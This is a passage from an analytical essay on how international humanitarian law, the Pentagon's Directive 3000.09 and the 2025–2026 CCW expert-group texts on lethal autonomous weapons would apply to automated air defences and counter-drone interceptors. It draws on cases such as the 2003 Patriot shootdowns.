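These figures are illustrative and leave out much that makes the defense harder. The radar needs time to form a track before anyone can judge it, some tracks are birds, some shots miss, and two operators may pick the same drone. The table also makes the defense look harder than it often is, because it assumes that all 100 drones arrive at one battery at once. Real raids often last hours and are met by many batteries.

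Detecting drones earlier can reduce the need for automation. Three operators can handle the slow raid if they see it at ten kilometres. Ukraine tracks Gerans with thousands of microphones as well as radars, so its crews often have many minutes' warning. Crews have the least time against fast drones, drones that fly low behind buildings, and drones launched from nearby. Some attack drones no longer need a radio link that a defender could jam. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the V2U, which Russia began using in February 2025 and which can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator.

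### How existing defenses divide the work

The Phalanx gun has protected American warships since 1980. Its radar tracks both the incoming missile and the gun's own shells, and a computer uses the two tracks to correct the aim. In automatic mode, the computer also controls when the gun fires. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so the crew's main decision is whether to put the gun in that mode. The US Army later mounted the gun on trailers to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar bombs. Because helicopters used the same airspace, the Army generally had a person approve each engagement.

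Israel's Iron Dome tracks incoming rockets by radar, and its software predicts where they will land and screens out those heading for open ground. An operator normally approves launches against the rest. The predictions help the operator judge what will happen if no one fires, and so whether an interception is worth the risk to people below.

Active protection systems on vehicles leave no time for a person to approve each interception. A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 300 metres a second reaches a tank 100 metres away in a third of a second. Israel's Trophy system detects the grenade and destroys it with a burst of small projectiles. The crew decides only when to switch the system on, and nearby infantry have to know to keep their distance.

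With most of the interceptor drones that Ukraine began using in large numbers in 2025, a radar operator points out the target and a pilot wearing video goggles flies the interceptor toward it. On some models, software takes over for the last few hundred metres. The American Merops system, which NATO forces brought to Poland and Romania in late 2025, can also home on a target by itself.

The Pentagon classifies most such interceptors as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the reissued Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does, so an interceptor that guides itself to that target in the last few seconds is still semi-autonomous.

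The number of available pilots limits how many targets these drones can intercept at once. If an interception takes five minutes of flying, a pilot who handles one interceptor at a time can't deal with a second target in a 60-second raid. This gives armies a reason to automate the whole flight, and adding automatic target selection may then require only a change to a software setting. Just Security describes a similar case among attack drones, Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself but still requires an operator to approve each engagement. The same drone could therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how each army configures it.

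### Whether a person must approve each shot

AP I doesn't expressly require a person to approve every shot. Some of its duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC takes this wording as evidence that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. A machine can measure a target's speed or compare its shape with a stored profile, but a person who knows the context must judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the machine's measurements are good enough to rely on.

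The ICRC demands that a crew assess every possible engagement in advance, when it activates the interceptor, but doesn't conclude that an operator must press a button for every drone. The ICRC finds a precedent in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes. A crew can assess every possible engagement only if it limits what might happen, for example by restricting the area, the time and the kinds of target.

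At an online GGE consultation in May 2025, the US delegation said that neither treaty nor customary law requires human control of weapons. It accepted that such control is one way to comply with IHL, but not the only way. This account comes from *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), published by WILPF, which supports new rules.

Several American allies agreed with much of this. Australia said human control is a means of complying with the law and not a separate duty. Britain accepted that IHL doesn't expressly require human control but called it essential for compliance. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France also emphasised the earlier stages, such as programming and setting the limits of a mission, but said some situations call for more direct control. Even the ICRC told the meeting that it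 wanted only control over the weapon's effects, not direct physical control at all times.

Human Rights Watch came closest to requiring a human decision for each shot. According to Varella, it argued that a person must weigh civilian harm against military advantage at the time of a specific attack, because conditions change quickly. The argument has some force over a city, where an assessment that assumed residents were in their basements at two in the morning is out of date by eight, when they are walking to work.

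Human Rights Watch also observed that a kill switch is useful only to the extent that an operator has time to use it. In the fast raid above, one supervisor watching 100 automatic engagements in 20 seconds has an average of a fifth of a second for each. The supervisor could stop the whole battery but could not realistically veto individual shots. An army that calls this human supervision should specify whether it means the ability to stop the battery or to veto each shot.

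The American position is stronger on whether the law requires approval for each shot. No treaty article requires it, and states disagree too openly to have formed a customary rule. The ICRC is more persuasive about what the duties everyone accepts require in practice, because an officer can't judge expected harm without knowing roughly where and when the weapon will fire. It is fairly easy to justify switching on an automatic gun for twenty minutes over a harbor that controllers have cleared of aircraft, but harder to justify leaving it on all winter beside a working airport.

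### Targets that are easy and hard to recognise

Objects that are military by nature, such as an incoming Geran-2 drone, remain military objectives between a weapon's activation and its firing. They also tend to look different from civilian objects. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to recognise a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger. A weapon set to recognise utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed, however, could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

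The sky also has fewer objects in it than a street. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader to argue that machines can't replace human judgment in close ground combat. Ramos's example is a human error. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorized fire, and two Rangers were wounded. But Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where objects are fewer and move more predictably.

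Airspace over a city at war can be much less orderly than Ramos's examples, especially below a few hundred metres. Crewed aircraft are one difficulty. An enemy fighter jet is a military objective by nature, with or without a crew, but IHL protects medical aircraft, and AP I forbids attacks on aircrew parachuting from an aircraft in distress. Light aircraft are harder to classify. Ukraine has converted the A-22, a two-seat sport plane, into a long-range attack drone, so the plane's shape no longer shows whether anyone is on board. An interceptor needs other evidence, such as the plane's course, a radio reply or a flight plan.

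A small commercial drone, like a borrowed truck, can become a military objective through its use. A soldier and a wedding photographer may fly the same model of quadcopter, but the soldier's is a military objective because of what it is used for. An attached grenade makes military use easier to establish, provided the sensor can detect it. AP I also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. Near the front there may be little doubt, since few civilians fly drones there, but fifty kilometres behind it, an automatic weapon set to attack all quadcopters would be hard to justify legally. A ban on civilian flights would make an unknown drone more suspicious, but breaking the ban does not make a hobbyist's drone a military objective.

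Shooting down an ally's fighter by mistake doesn't breach the principle of distinction, which protects civilians. But the weakness that leads a system to mistake a friendly jet for a missile could also lead it to mistake an airliner for one. The Department of Defense calls both errors "unintended engagement", a term that covers force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack.

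### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On March 23, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence Board of Inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad, and the aircraft's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery also lacked some of the equipment for sharing information with other units. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms.

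On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original Directive 3000.09, the officers in charge had kept the launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false missile appeared, they ordered the launchers made ready, not realising that this amounted to an order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched without any further command.

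A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It credited the system with engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even at a rate of one serious error per million observations, two such errors would be expected in two million observations. The task force also criticised the system's largely automatic operation and recommended giving operators more control.

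The two cases give little support to either side of the dispute over human decisions. A person approved the shot at the Tornado, but this did not prevent the mistake because the crew had little information beyond what the system had given them. More automation would not have prevented it either, since the system's classification was wrong. Human approval protects people mainly when the operator can check the classification against an independent source, such as an air-traffic feed or a call to another unit.

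Later accidents at sea followed a similar pattern. In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea after failing to identify it as friendly. Both missiles malfunctioned. That December the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its crew mistook returning jets for anti-ship missiles. The two aviators ejected. A Navy investigation, released a year later, found problems with the ship's identification and data-sharing systems and concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given the information available. People gave the order to fire in both cases, as in many earlier air-defense disasters, so these accidents don't show that a person would outperform a machine.

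### Reviewing an interceptor that learns

Machine learning makes the legal review harder because engineers train a model to recognise drones from examples instead of writing out the rule, and the model may learn a pattern they never intended. If most of the training images of enemy drones show a grey sky, the model may treat a grey sky as a sign of an enemy drone.

A reviewer must first establish that whatever matches the target profile is a military objective. The ICRC then wants assurance about each later step, including the sensor's accuracy, the software's reliability and the accuracy of the strike. The user must also understand how night, bad weather, deception and enemy countermeasures affect performance. Tests of an interceptor should include objects it must not attack, such as birds, ambulance helicopters, sport planes, police drones and the army's other interceptors. They should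 also include objects missing from its training data, since a model may assign an unfamiliar aircraft to the most similar category in that data.

Showing that an interceptor rarely makes mistakes takes many tests. If it makes none in n independent trials, its error rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a mistake. If, for illustration, 200 friendly or civilian aircraft pass a battery each day, an error rate of one in 10,000 would lead it to wrongly select about seven of them as targets each year. Simulations can provide enough trials, but 30,000 passes by the same simulated helicopter amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests.

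The review also depends on when the interceptor's model stops learning. If engineers freeze the model before the army uses it, the tests apply to the weapon that crews will fire. An interceptor that keeps learning after activation may strike in circumstances that nobody foresaw, and the ICRC considers such a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature. A reviewer would have good reason to reject an interceptor that changes its targeting criteria during a raid.

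Frequent updates are a more common difficulty, because each one may require a new legal review. The Department of Defense requires developers to show that they can rapidly retrain the software on new data, which is sensible in air defense because an enemy can change a drone's shape or paint within weeks. It also requires testing after changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work, and an analysis of unexpected emergent behavior. An army could update quickly but carefully by running every update through a fixed set of tests and sending an update back for legal review if it adds a type of target or a new setting.

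Buyers of finished products have fewer ways to assess or change them. Huijgen and Janssens note that a buyer may be able to get performance data from the manufacturer. By then, though, the engineers have settled the design, and the software may be too opaque for anyone to assess its legal effects.

### The American exemption for local defense

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a "human in the loop". Before the directive was reissued in 2023, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that this phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

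The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, and one exemption fits air defense closely. It covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" and attack only materiel, meaning equipment. The weapons must protect an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or other platform with people on board. The sensors and launchers can be elsewhere on a network. The supervisor must be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

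An automatic gun that protects an air base from a mass drone raid easily qualifies for the exemption from senior review. A system that protects a whole city is less certain to qualify. A staffed power station may count as an installation with personnel, but an empty substation probably doesn't, and a residential district isn't an installation in the ordinary sense. An interceptor that hunts drones 50 kilometres away may not count as "local defense". Uses outside the exemption need senior review, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive in cases of urgent military need, but falling outside it doesn't make them unlawful or contrary to the directive.

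Another exemption covers autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and it does not require an operator to supervise them. It may cover some electronic defenses against drones, although "non-lethal" is misleading for a jammer that diverts armed drones.

The exemptions remove a layer of approval but leave the legal duties in place. An exempt weapon still needs realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators and a design that allows for human judgment. Officials must also document why it qualifies for the exemption. The directive is national policy, so it can't relax American forces' obligations under IHL or create rules for anyone else.

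A crew might also avoid the autonomous category by approving targets in groups. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. If 100 drones approaching together count as such a group, the operator makes one decision instead of 100. But groups can break up. In an example from Just Security, a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a group of tanks, and the tanks then scatter. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. Drones in a raid can separate just as easily, and a light aircraft might fly in among them.

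The 2023 reissue changed procedure more than substance. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group, but imposed no major new limits on development. A larger revision may follow. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is the best available guide.

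*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November to speed up the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Faster purchases could leave less time for the testing that exempt systems still need.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that operators be able to supervise systems, stop them and take manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central database of failures and near misses. The database could be especially useful for interceptors, because when a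 battery misclassifies an airliner but doesn't fire, there is no wreckage to investigate.

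## The draft rules on autonomous weapons and what they would do to air defense

Whether new rules on autonomous weapons would bind an air-defense battery depends mostly on how they describe the weapons they cover. The GGE, the expert group that drafts those rules under the CCW, changed its description considerably in its last nine months of work. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 18, 2025, plainly covered automatic guns that shoot only at drones. The convention's 128 parties agreed on the final report during the night of September 4, 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The description in that report adds a reference to loss of life, which might seem to leave those guns out.

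Neither text is binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly reminded delegates that they were formulating elements of a possible instrument, not negotiating a treaty. The wording still matters because states are likely to start from it if they write a treaty.

### How "loss of life" entered the text

The December draft covered any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target of any kind without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A note added that a system is covered even if it can be used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy objects. Another note allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which could have included air defense systems.

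When the GGE began its last week of meetings on August 31, 2026, the draft still did not require a weapon to be lethal. Several governments wanted that requirement, according to machine-generated transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States, India and Israel asked for the words "with lethal force". Russia proposed "causing death to a person" and complained that the draft also covered attacks on inanimate infrastructure, which it considered outside the group's mandate. China wanted to limit the description to systems designed to kill people and capable of doing so.

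France and Austria replied that IHL has no category of lethality. Norway objected that if a weapon's status depended on whether somebody died, nobody could classify it until it had been fired. It added that a test based on design would cover only weapons meant for use against people, and that intentions are hard to prove because most weapons are built to produce a physical effect that users can put to different purposes.

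The compromise is in paragraph 25 of the final report. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, analyses its wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The weapons and components must be "operating together", and the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The text includes the reference to death that Russia and the United States sought, but ties it to what the system can do, as Norway wanted.

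Shortly before the adoption, the chair read his understanding of the paragraph into the record, which is preserved in a United Nations transcript. In his reading, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. A system's intended purpose and primary function don't matter, and the group had considered proposals to include such criteria without adopting them. Only Turkey spoke afterwards, mainly about other paragraphs. The chair's statement is good evidence of what the text means, but it isn't part of the text, and a government that dislikes it can say that it never agreed to it.

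### Whether a weapon that only shoots drones is covered

Paragraph 25 very probably covers an automatic gun that has only ever fired at drones, because its radar could mistake a light aircraft for a drone and its shells would kill the pilot. The crew's intention to shoot only at machines doesn't exempt the gun, because the chair's reading does not depend on purpose.

An interceptor drone whose software accepts only uncrewed targets is harder to classify. One can argue that a system is "capable" only if it can find and choose, by itself, a target whose destruction kills someone. An interceptor that recognises only the shape of a Geran-2 can't do that, except by mistake. Another argument for this reading is that nearly every weapon can kill somebody, so if a lethal warhead were enough, the states that fought for the new reference to death would have gained almost nothing.

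There are two answers to this. The first is that paragraph 25 doesn't specify whose life must be lost, and the wreckage of a drone can kill a person on the street. That answer is rather broad, because it would also cover an automatic jammer that diverts armed drones into apartment buildings, provided that a jammer counts as a weapon. The second, stronger answer is that software limits are easy to change. An interceptor that recognises only Gerans in March may recognise helicopters in April. If coverage depended on the current settings, each update could move the same weapon in or out of the rules. The interceptor is probably covered, but a government could make a respectable case that it isn't.

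A net or a weak laser that only blinds cameras would more easily fall outside, since neither is likely to kill anyone when it works as intended. (A net can still bring down a drone with a live warhead.)

The phrase "operating together" is a separate problem for air defense, which increasingly depends on networks of sensors. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, because networked sensors, computers and weapons can work together loosely, and the combination may change from one engagement to the next.

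Sari's literal reading might cover some of the thousands of microphones that track Gerans in Ukraine, if their data fed an automatic interceptor. Sari points out that states might then have to conduct a legal review of equipment that is not itself a weapon. That would go further than Huijgen and Janssens, who exclude software that only collects data. In the August debate, Israel worried about including outside sources of information, while Russia wanted systems covered even when their sensors, command post and launcher are in different places.

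### When the crew chooses the targets

Paragraph 25 does not cover a system when the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". A crew can therefore take its weapon outside the paragraph by choosing the targets itself, but setting only the characteristics of potential targets is not enough.

The word "group" worried several delegations. The ICRC feared that it could be read as a whole class, such as all tanks, and suggested "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan pointed out that soldiers usually define a group by its characteristics, so a loose reading of the exception would leave little for the rule to cover. The chair kept his word order but recorded an understanding close to Pakistan's. The group must be one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name a category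 and the machine decides which objects in it to attack, the draft rules cover the system.

If an operator sees thirty drones crossing the coast and sends interceptors after those thirty, the draft rules don't cover the system. They do cover it if the operator tells the interceptors to attack any Geran that appears before dawn, even if the same thirty drones arrive. The December draft had no exception for the first case, so it probably covered both. The change favors defenders who have good radar coverage and can pick out a formation early.

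Brazil wanted to add a condition that the crew determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". It was concerned about loitering munitions that search for hours or days, during which the situation on the ground may change considerably. Switzerland and Peru liked the idea, and Norway called it promising. The condition could have brought interceptors that circle over a city back under the rules, even when an operator had assigned them a formation. The chair's recorded reading of the final wording does not include it.

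### Requests to exclude air defense

In the August 31 morning debate on paragraph 25, delegations requested exemptions for air defense only indirectly, without naming it. China asked the group to leave out long-existing weapons that international law already regulates, and worried that one sentence might cover ordinary missiles. Russia had earlier asked to exclude existing systems with a high degree of automation. According to Norway, some delegations wanted to avoid covering close-in weapon systems (such as the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns) and certain fire-and-forget munitions.

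The proposals on lethality and design would have had much the same effect. Phalanx is designed to destroy missiles, so a description limited to weapons designed to kill people would have excluded it, along with most other missile defenses. It would also have excluded a drone designed to hunt tanks, even though its attacks would kill their crews. The chair was reluctant to copy design language from another CCW protocol, which he said was not the convention's most glamorous.

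Norway answered that including close-in guns would do no harm, because they raise no particular concerns about human judgment and control. It thought states should begin with a broad description, because narrowing it later would be easier than widening it. Pakistan made the related point that the paragraph itself neither prohibits nor permits anything, and that the consequences come from other provisions. Italy wanted to leave any exclusion of specific systems to later negotiations.

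These replies are persuasive for a gun on a warship if the other provisions stay close to existing law, but would be much less so if a later treaty added stricter ones. The Holy See, for example, asked the group to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and also those "whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", which is stricter than the proportionality rule. In the invented example of ten drones heading for a headquarters, guns reduced expected civilian deaths by about 40% overall but caused some themselves. The Holy See's proposal would have barred a commander from using those guns in automatic mode.

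Other governments asked only for general protection of their defense needs. Algeria, speaking for the African parties, wanted measures that would not constrain lawful technologies for legitimate security and defense. Ukraine, which probably has more at stake in air defense than any other party, supported the draft as a basis and did not request an exemption. It asked the group to consider how armies would realistically use these weapons and warned that an instrument would be effective only if states were ready to accept it.

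### The limits that an interceptor would have to meet

The December draft from the GGE on LAWS prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in attack "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". A fixed gun meets this requirement fairly easily because its range, its arcs of fire and where its shells will fall are known. It is harder to show that a swarm of interceptors that divide targets among themselves meets it, because the commander may not know which interceptor will be over which street. The commander doesn't need to know this if an interception anywhere in the permitted area would be acceptable.

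The draft then said that states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out by itself. It set no figures. Suppose that each engagement has a 70% chance of stopping a drone, and that a battery keeps firing at each drone until it is down. A raid of n drones then takes on average this many engagements, where p is the chance of success:

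n/p

If each engagement has a 70% chance of stopping a drone, a battery needs an average of about 143 engagements (100/0.7) to stop 100 drones. If an officer capped it at 100 engagements, it would stop about 70 drones and then stop firing with about 30 still in the air. A cap of 160 would be enough to stop all 100 in about 98% of such raids.

A cap can also be renewable, which does little to hinder the defense. If an operator approves 40 engagements at a time and needs five seconds for each approval, four approvals take 20 seconds, while approving 100 drones one by one takes 500 seconds. Each renewal also gives the operator a chance to notice a problem, such as a battery that has used up 40 engagements on a flock of geese.

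Limits on area affect interceptor drones more than guns. An interceptor that flies at 80 metres a second for five minutes can reach a point 24 kilometres away, so a single launch site covers about 1,800 square kilometres, an area somewhat larger than Greater London. The December draft called for states to keep autonomous weapons within "a defined perimeter". A commander could draw the perimeter to include farmland and water but exclude dense districts, though the interceptors could not then follow an attacking drone that got past the outer ring.

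The deactivation condition was the easiest to meet. Weapons had to allow timely deactivation "and/or" contain a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them. The second option matters in air defense because the enemy may jam the link an operator would use to recall an interceptor. An interceptor that disarms itself after losing the link for ten seconds would qualify, as would a gun that its crew can switch off, even though the crew cannot recall shells already fired.

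The draft also required that a weapon be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning in real time. This need not stop interceptors from swapping targets in flight. If the mission is to destroy Gerans inside a certain area until four in the morning, switching from one Geran to another does not change its parameters. An interceptor would violate the rule if it learned a new type of target during the raid, or extended its own area because drones were escaping.

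Turkey worried about weapons that need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves under enemy jamming. Before the adoption, it recorded its understanding that the clause, by then paragraph 36(d), permits autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". It also declared that references to control and human judgment don't require constant, direct human control. Both understandings suit a defender, though they are Turkey's own interpretations.

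### What the last week removed

Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The adopted report no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It covers only IHL, while earlier versions also covered the rest of international law. It still affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment, and still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

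Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on scale among the losses. When the chair presented his last full revision on September 3, he said he had split one of the measures on human control in two but kept all of it, because many delegations considered it essential. He announced no change to the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit.

For air defense, the most significant cut is probably explainability. Engineers often can't explain why a neural network classified an object as a drone, so a strict requirement might have kept the best classifiers out of interceptors. According to the chair, the remaining text requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A crew could meet that requirement with good test results, without knowing how the network classifies objects. The word "reliability" was also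 removed, but an unreliable interceptor would still endanger the people underneath, and the officer who switches it on still has to judge what it will hit.

The cuts also move responsibility toward that officer. The December draft required states to consider its prohibitions and measures in "the design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. If the text covers only use, a manufacturer has less reason to build in a geographical limit or a renewable cap, and a crew can't add one during a raid. Paragraph 37, on legal reviews, fills part of the gap, but Turkey insists that each state conducts reviews only according to its own obligations.

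### The exception for countermeasures

Defenders want to practise against the weapons they expect to face, including unlawful ones, and the December draft allowed for this. It prohibited states from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, but made an exception for training and "the development of countermeasures". States could keep only the minimum quantity necessary and had to destroy the weapons afterwards. The Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a similar exception that also covers countermeasures.

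The exception permitted "retention, acquisition, or transfer" but did not mention manufacture. A laboratory could have captured an enemy swarm or received one from an ally, but it is less clear whether it could have built a copy. The phrase "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring" implies that manufacture is one way of acquiring a weapon, so the exception arguably covered it. A laboratory might need to build copies because captured drones are often damaged, and a realistic test of a swarm defense might require fifty working ones.

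The whole paragraph was deleted on September 3. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He added that the issue could return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, but none of them mentioned countermeasures. Austria described the paragraph as dealing with manufacturing and other issues.

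Losing the exception does not harm defenders for now, because the ban it applied to was dropped too. But if negotiators restore a ban on possession without the exception, a law-abiding state could have to train its interceptors only against simulations while a state outside the treaty practised with real weapons.

### What the ICRC would add

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC accepted the July draft as a good enough basis for negotiations and proposed two additions. The first would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are designed or used in a way that lets a person's presence, approach or touch set them off, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This prohibition's wording closely follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC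 lists missiles as its first example, then tanks, military radars and warships.

The second addition would have restored a restriction that the chair had removed. The ICRC traces it to earlier drafts, including the December one, which asked states to use these weapons only against "military objects". That phrase is vaguer than the ICRC's wording, since a hotel full of soldiers is also a military object in the ordinary sense.

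A defender would keep nearly everything it needs against long-range raids. Cruise missiles, Geran drones and fighter jets are all military by nature. The ban on targeting people shouldn't protect a jet just because it has a pilot, since the weapon's target profile represents an aircraft, not a person.

The ICRC's rule would restrict air defenses more near the front. Soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine use commercial quadcopters to find targets, and these are military objectives only through their use. Under the rule, an automatic gun could not attack them, though a person could still select one and shoot it down. Small attack drones that workshops build from commercial parts and a warhead seem to be military objectives by nature, because they are made only for attack. But a sensor may not be able to distinguish the two types from a distance. In that case, an army would need a person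 to decide whether to attack most small drones in the area where they are most numerous.

The rule would restrict air defense less if it treated a quadcopter as military by nature once soldiers had fitted it with a release mechanism for grenades. But a reconnaissance quadcopter may have no visible modification, and stretching "by nature" to include it would weaken the protection that the ICRC wants for cars, trucks and buses.

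The chair's summary of his September 3 revision mentions neither addition. On the opening day of the session, Stop Killer Robots called the elements a bare minimum and objected that they did not address weapons that target people. Sri Lanka wanted an unconditional ban on such weapons. States can revive both proposals when they resume drafting.

### Three systems under each text

In automatic mode, a missile-defense gun on a harbor wall fires at anything that approaches above a certain speed on a certain course. The December draft covers such a gun, and so does the adopted report, on the chair's reading. Defenders could still use it under either text, because the crew can switch it on only for the length of an alert, block the arcs that cross the city and stop it at any time. The magazine also limits the number of engagements. Phalanx, one such gun, holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for some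 fifteen bursts of 100. Neither text covers the gun if a person approves every target.

The twenty interceptor drones share radar data and divide the targets among themselves. Their status under the adopted report depends on the operator's order, so the same unit may be outside the rules under one order and inside them under another. An army would be unwise to train its crews for two legal regimes, so it would probably apply the stricter one throughout. Setting up each patrol would then include limiting its area, duration and number of engagements. Under the ICRC's additions, the interceptors could be used against Gerans but not against off-the-shelf quadcopters.

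The turret stands on the edge of an air base close to the front. It shoots down small drones and, when its sensors detect a launch, also fires at the people who launched them. Both texts cover it, and neither bans it outright. The December draft said only that targets "should" be limited to "military objects", which suggests that the turret should not choose people as targets, and the chair had removed that limit by July. Existing law still applies, and it is demanding. A drone crew may be wounded or surrendering when the turret fires, in which case the law forbids attacking them. A farmer may be standing where the launch took place. It is difficult to see how a camera and a heat sensor could identify such cases in two seconds.

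The ICRC's first addition would make the turret unlawful. The prohibition applies to weapons "designed or used" to target people, so leaving that function switched off might not be enough, and the manufacturer would have to sell a version without it. A person could still aim the gun at a launch crew, because the weapon would not be selecting the target. But the two versions may differ only in software, in which case an inspector could not tell them apart by looking at the turret.

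| System | December 2025 draft | Adopted report | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defense gun in automatic mode | Covered, can meet the limits | Very probably covered, can meet the limits | Allowed against missiles and purpose-built attack drones |
| Interceptor drones sent after one formation | Probably covered | Not covered | Additions would not apply |
| Interceptor drones set to attack a class of drone | Covered | Probably covered, but open to argument | Allowed if the class is military by nature |
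| Turret that also fires at launch crews | Covered, should be limited to "military objects" | Covered, must comply with existing law | Banned |

The draft rules in the three columns would do little to restrict a state that buys only the gun and the interceptors. The ICRC's stricter condition that no civilians be present would change the first and third rows completely.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

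The GGE's report recommended that the parties endorse the set of elements, without prejudice to future discussions, at the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16 to 20. It also recommended that they decide by consensus how the group's work should continue, which meant any party could block the next mandate.

By early September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch reported that 70 of them were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its membership. Brazil had spoken for 39 parties, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, that considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. Austria wanted a protocol. At the preparatory meeting a few days after the report's adoption, it said that another mandate merely to deliberate would not solve anything, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the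 High Contracting Parties*.

Russia, still opposed to new restrictions, told the same meeting that the GGE should remain "a forum for discussions". Turkey had already said that the group's work should not be a step toward a binding instrument. Britain asked for a mandate that would build on the report and keep its consensus, while China wanted one that all parties could accept. Neither Britain nor China committed itself to a treaty in its statement.

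The outcome was closer to Russia's position than one would expect from the numbers. The majority wanted a treaty mandate but got only two more years for the GGE to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal form remains undecided. Still, the group now has a drafting task, which is more than the discussion forum Russia described in September.

Air-defense planners therefore face no new treaty limits from the CCW before the end of 2028, and perhaps none after that. They have two years to ask for an exemption, since the parties may still revise paragraph 25. A clause modeled on the cluster convention's exemption for air defense would fit interceptor drones poorly, because a software update might let the same drone attack trucks. Exempting a kind of engagement would be safer than exempting a kind of weapon. Negotiators could, for instance, relax the limits on duration and numbers only while a weapon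 is firing at uncrewed weapons in flight, and apply the full rules whenever it engages any other target.

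## Defense in peacetime and by civilians

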